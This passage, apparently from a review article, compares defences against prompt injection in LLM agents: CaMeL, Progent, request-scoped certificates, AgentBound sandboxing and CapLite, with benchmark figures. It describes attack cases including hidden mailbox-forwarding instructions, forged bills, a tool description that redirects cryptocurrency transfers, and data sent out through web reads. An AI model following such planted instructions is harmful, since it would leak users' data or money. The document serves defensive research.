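The policies matter as much as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with the policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using MiMo-v2.5. With them on, no attack succeeded, but the agent became far less useful. Two other attacks succeeded without the checks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave control of the plan back to the file's author.

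### Certificates based on the user's request

In Zhu and Wang's design, a server issues a short-lived certificate based only on the user's own message. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user requested, the records concerned, any limits such as a maximum amount, and an expiry time. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the server hides the export tool from the agent and refuses any export the agent attempts. The server also checks the contents of each call, so if the user asked for an entry of 23.50, the agent can't create one of 2,350. A certificate can only remove permissions the agent already has.

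The researchers ran 34 invented tasks three times with each of three open-weight models. Their system can carry out an action or save it as a draft for a person to review, and they counted the two separately. In 198 runs with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system completed no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of these drafts, the attack inflated an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record.

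The other 108 runs were ordinary requests, and the agent completed none of them outright. It produced a usable draft in 36 and made an invalid call in 67. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence of useful protection. The certificates may not be the reason for that absence, because the underlying system already sends risky actions to review. In separate scripted tests, that system completed no unsafe actions even without certificates. Zhu and Wang did not run the real models without certificates, so they cannot isolate the certificates' effect.

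They also applied a stricter check to the records of the same runs. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote this check after seeing the failures, so it might do worse on new tasks.

### Confining the tool server

Progent and CaMeL address hostile text in the data an agent reads. Zhu and Wang also consider misleading tool names and descriptions, but exclude tools whose software is malicious. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious or faulty tool servers. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, so a server that should only look up addresses could also read password files.

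AgentBound requires each server to have a manifest, a list of the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user limits these abilities to a particular folder or web address. The server then runs in a container, a type of sandbox that blocks everything else. In one test, a maps server secretly switched from Google's address to an attacker's, and the container blocked the connection.

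AgentBound stopped all the attacks from eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers, taken from two public collections, and some of the attacks from a ninth. It missed an attack from a server that tells the time. That server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another wallet. The agent makes those transfers through a different server, over a permitted connection, so the container did not block the redirected transfer.

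The protection added less than half a second to a server's start and under a millisecond, on average, to each operation afterwards. Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many user tasks an agent completed, so their results can't be ranked against Progent's or CaMeL's.

### Paying one electricity bill

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay this month's electricity bill". The agent can read and send mail and make bank payments. The mailbox contains the real bill, for £92, and two hostile emails. One is a newsletter with a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The other is a forged bill, also for £92, with the forger's account number.

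Under Progent, the first rules might allow the agent to search the mail but not to pay anyone, because the request doesn't name an account or an amount. After the agent reads a bill, the model proposes a rule allowing a payment of £92 to the account on the bill. This rule allows more than the earlier ones do, so the user has to approve it.

Under CaMeL, the planning model writes a program that finds the bill, has the second model extract the account and amount, and makes one payment. The interpreter records that both values came from an email, and the policy then determines whether the payment is allowed.

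| Call | Does Progent permit it? | Does CaMeL permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the electricity bill | Yes | Yes |
| Read unrelated mail | Yes, if read-only tools are always allowed | Only if the program includes that step |
| Forward the mailbox to the stranger | Only if the user approves a wider rule | No, because the program has no such step |
| Pay the real bill | After approval | If the policy accepts an account number from an email, or the user confirms it |
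| Pay the forged bill | If the user approves the forger's account | On the same terms as the real bill |
| Pay the real bill twice | Yes, because the rule sets no limit on the number of payments | Yes, if the agent runs the program again |

Both designs handle the newsletter well, though Progent depends on the user to refuse a wider rule if the model proposes one. Neither can tell the forged bill from the real one, because software can establish that an account number came from an email but not that the email is truthful. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment directed by a document, which is outside CaMeL's stated threat model.

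A bank could supply a list of accounts the user has paid before. A policy could then accept the electricity company's usual account automatically and require the user to check a new one. Without such a list, CapLite, Xu and colleagues' system, would stop and ask the user, because the request contains neither the account nor the amount. A certificate would have no amount to enforce, the same weakness that made many of Zhu and Wang's drafts unsafe.

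### Usefulness against restriction

Xu and colleagues provide the best direct comparison, because they ran several designs on AgentDojo with the same models and attacks. They used the original designers' algorithms and instructions and changed little more than the connection to the models. Each figure below is an average or total over 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough to have 12 billion parameters or fewer:

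| Design | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Text tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

When the agent was under attack, Progent prevented about 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about a fifth. CaMeL prevented 99% and reduced completed tasks by nearly half. Which is better depends on what the agent does. A failed summary wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while a successful attack on a bank account may cost thousands of pounds.

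The averages hide large differences between models. With Gemma-4-12B, which reliably wrote working programs, CaMeL lowered the tasks completed under attack only from 63% to 56% and reduced successful attacks from 357 to none. Qwen3.6-35B completed more tasks than Gemma without a defence, but CaMeL lowered its completion rate from 78% to 48%. How much a restriction reduces task completion therefore depends on how well a particular model can work within it, and general ability is a poor guide to that.

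Progent's results here are much worse than its 1.0% attack success rate with GPT-4o, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the models differ, and because Shi and colleagues left out attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. In their tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without any defence, and Progent lowered that to 0.5%. When a model already resists most planted instructions, the same rules prevent fewer attacks, so their drawbacks are harder to justify for low-risk tasks.

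*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured token use on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. CaMeL increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000. The agent using CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task, which may account for some of the increase. These tasks come from a different benchmark, so the figures don't measure CaMeL's overhead in banking or office tasks.

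### Who writes the rules, and how often they are wrong

Even when software is guaranteed to enforce a policy, its protection depends on the policy being correct and complete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent. People rarely have time to write a policy for each request, so most of these designs leave at least some of that work to a model.

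Xu and colleagues found that the model's mistakes have different effects in different designs. In Progent, the model decides what to allow, and its mistakes let attacks through. At least one attack succeeded with 14 of the 15 models. The rules were also too strict in places, since the agent completed fewer tasks even when nobody attacked. In CaMeL, the model writes the program while people write the policies, so a mistake usually makes the task fail. With eight models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and with Granite-4.2-8B, 68% did.

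Models are better at recognising the kind of action a user wants than the exact limits on that action. On 55 requests, the three models Zhu and Wang tested identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the records it should apply to only 18% to 58% of the time. This is a serious weakness for purpose binding, because a permission to "make a payment" is hardly narrower than an ordinary OAuth scope if it leaves out the payee and the amount.

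AgentBound's rules are easier to write because a server needs the same general abilities every day. Bühler and colleagues had models write manifests from servers' code and documentation, then compared 48 of them with manifests written by people. The models' manifests matched the human ones on 96% of individual entries, but most entries record that a server doesn't need a microphone, a camera or some other unusual ability. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In most of the errors, the model left out an ability that the human had included, which would break a feature rather than expose the user's files.

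The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About three quarters did not reply. Of the 21 who reached a decision, 17 accepted the manifest, which is the basis for the paper's headline accuracy of 80.9%. Developers who reply to such a request may not be typical.

CapLite avoids the problem by setting the limits with fixed rules instead of a model. It treats a tool as read-only if its name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as an action if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay". It then requires any recipient, account or amount in an action to appear in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. No attack succeeded in the main test, but the agent completed fewer than a third of its tasks. When the researchers removed the final check, the share of tasks completed in the absence of attacks rose by 5.6 percentage points on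 average across eight models, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

Fixed rules also reflect somebody's judgment about what matters. CapLite doesn't restrict dates or message text in the same way, so planted text could still move a meeting or influence an email's wording.

### Needs that emerge during the task

A user's request doesn't always show what the task will require. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The agent has to open the email to learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. An attacker's instruction to use another tool would arrive the same way, as text in an email.

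Progent lets the agent ask for the extra tools and relies on whoever approves the request to tell the two apart. CaMeL's planning model has to foresee the steps and write code to process results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that researchers therefore had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. These only have to be written once for a set of tools, but they don't help when the goal is unknown.

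CapLite normally fixes its list of actions before the agent reads any results. Xu and colleagues tested a variant in which the planning model could add actions after reading them. Benign utility, averaged over eight models, rose from 25.6% to 27.7%, but the number of successful attacks rose from zero to 53 out of 7,432. That gain doesn't justify the added risk for an agent that handles payments, though it might for one that only edits drafts.

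Zhu and Wang suggest splitting such a task. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate would allow the agent only to search and show the results. After the user chose a record, the server would issue a second certificate for deleting only that record. This gives the user a specific question to answer when the answer matters. The process would be tedious for a to-do list with 20 items.

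### Harmless calls that are harmful together

An agent may be allowed to read a confidential report and to post on a public website, but not to post the report. A check that examines each call separately would let the agent read the report and then post it. Zhou and Zhang review several systems that check each call against earlier ones. SEAgent looks for dangerous patterns in a graph of the agents' actions. VIGIL checks the order of events and how values move between calls. Bounded Agents keeps a session history and a budget, and rejects forbidden combinations.

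Each system can check only the calls it observes, and someone has to specify which combinations of calls are dangerous. Zhou and Zhang compare how the designs work rather than how many attacks they stop, so their review doesn't show whether history-based checks outperform Progent or CaMeL.

Several agents can also exceed a limit together. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, and the main agent asks two helpers to buy it. Each helper has permission to buy one, so the user ends up with two even though neither helper exceeded its own limit. To prevent this, each helper must reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it. Checking the limit and reserving the purchase must be a single step, or both helpers could reserve the last allowed item at the same moment.

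The same record would help with the electricity bill. If the bank's reply never arrives, the agent doesn't know whether the £92 was paid. Ordinary payment software can retry with the same reference number, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. An agent might instead pay in two halves or through another service, and the bank would see these as new payments. The record should count the £92 as spent until the bank confirms otherwise.

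### Data that the agent may read

Rules that restrict actions but allow all reading can still let data escape. Xu and colleagues planted an instruction telling the agent to open an attacker's web page and include the text of another page in the address. Opening a page counts as reading, but this request also sends the text to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defence and in 21 with Progent. It never succeeded with CaMeL or with CapLite, which checks the destination of each read as well as each action.

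That test covers data that leaves during the task, but none of these experiments measured what happens to the data afterwards. For example, the agent has to read an electricity bill to pay it, and its operator could keep a copy. The bill shows how much power a household uses and may suggest when the home is empty. Like other labels, CaMeL's records restrict values only within the software that checks the records. Zhu and Wang write that a certificate is "not proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose".

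### From simulated tasks to long deployments

An AgentDojo run consists of one request from a trusted user, whereas a real agent may keep its access for months and receive thousands of emails. A small failure rate per run can therefore become a large risk. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one email will often stop similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures and change the text. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack adapted to Progent and found only marginal increases in success. This is encouraging, but a determined criminal could put in far more effort over a year.

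The experiments also leave out most of the human work these designs rely on. Zhu and Wang had no reviewers, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the 40 unsafe drafts a busy person would have approved. Xu and colleagues counted a task as failed whenever CapLite asked the user to confirm something. This understates CapLite's usefulness to people who would answer correctly, and it leaves open how often people would confirm a forged account number after months of using the agent.

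Tools also change over such periods. A service might begin sending data to another company without changing its name or the arguments it accepts, and a rule based on the name and arguments would still allow the call. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks in which permissions are withdrawn partway through a task, confirmations are lost, and several agents run at once. Such tests could reveal repeated payments and outdated approvals that a single successful run never shows, although the people and the passage of time would still be simulated.
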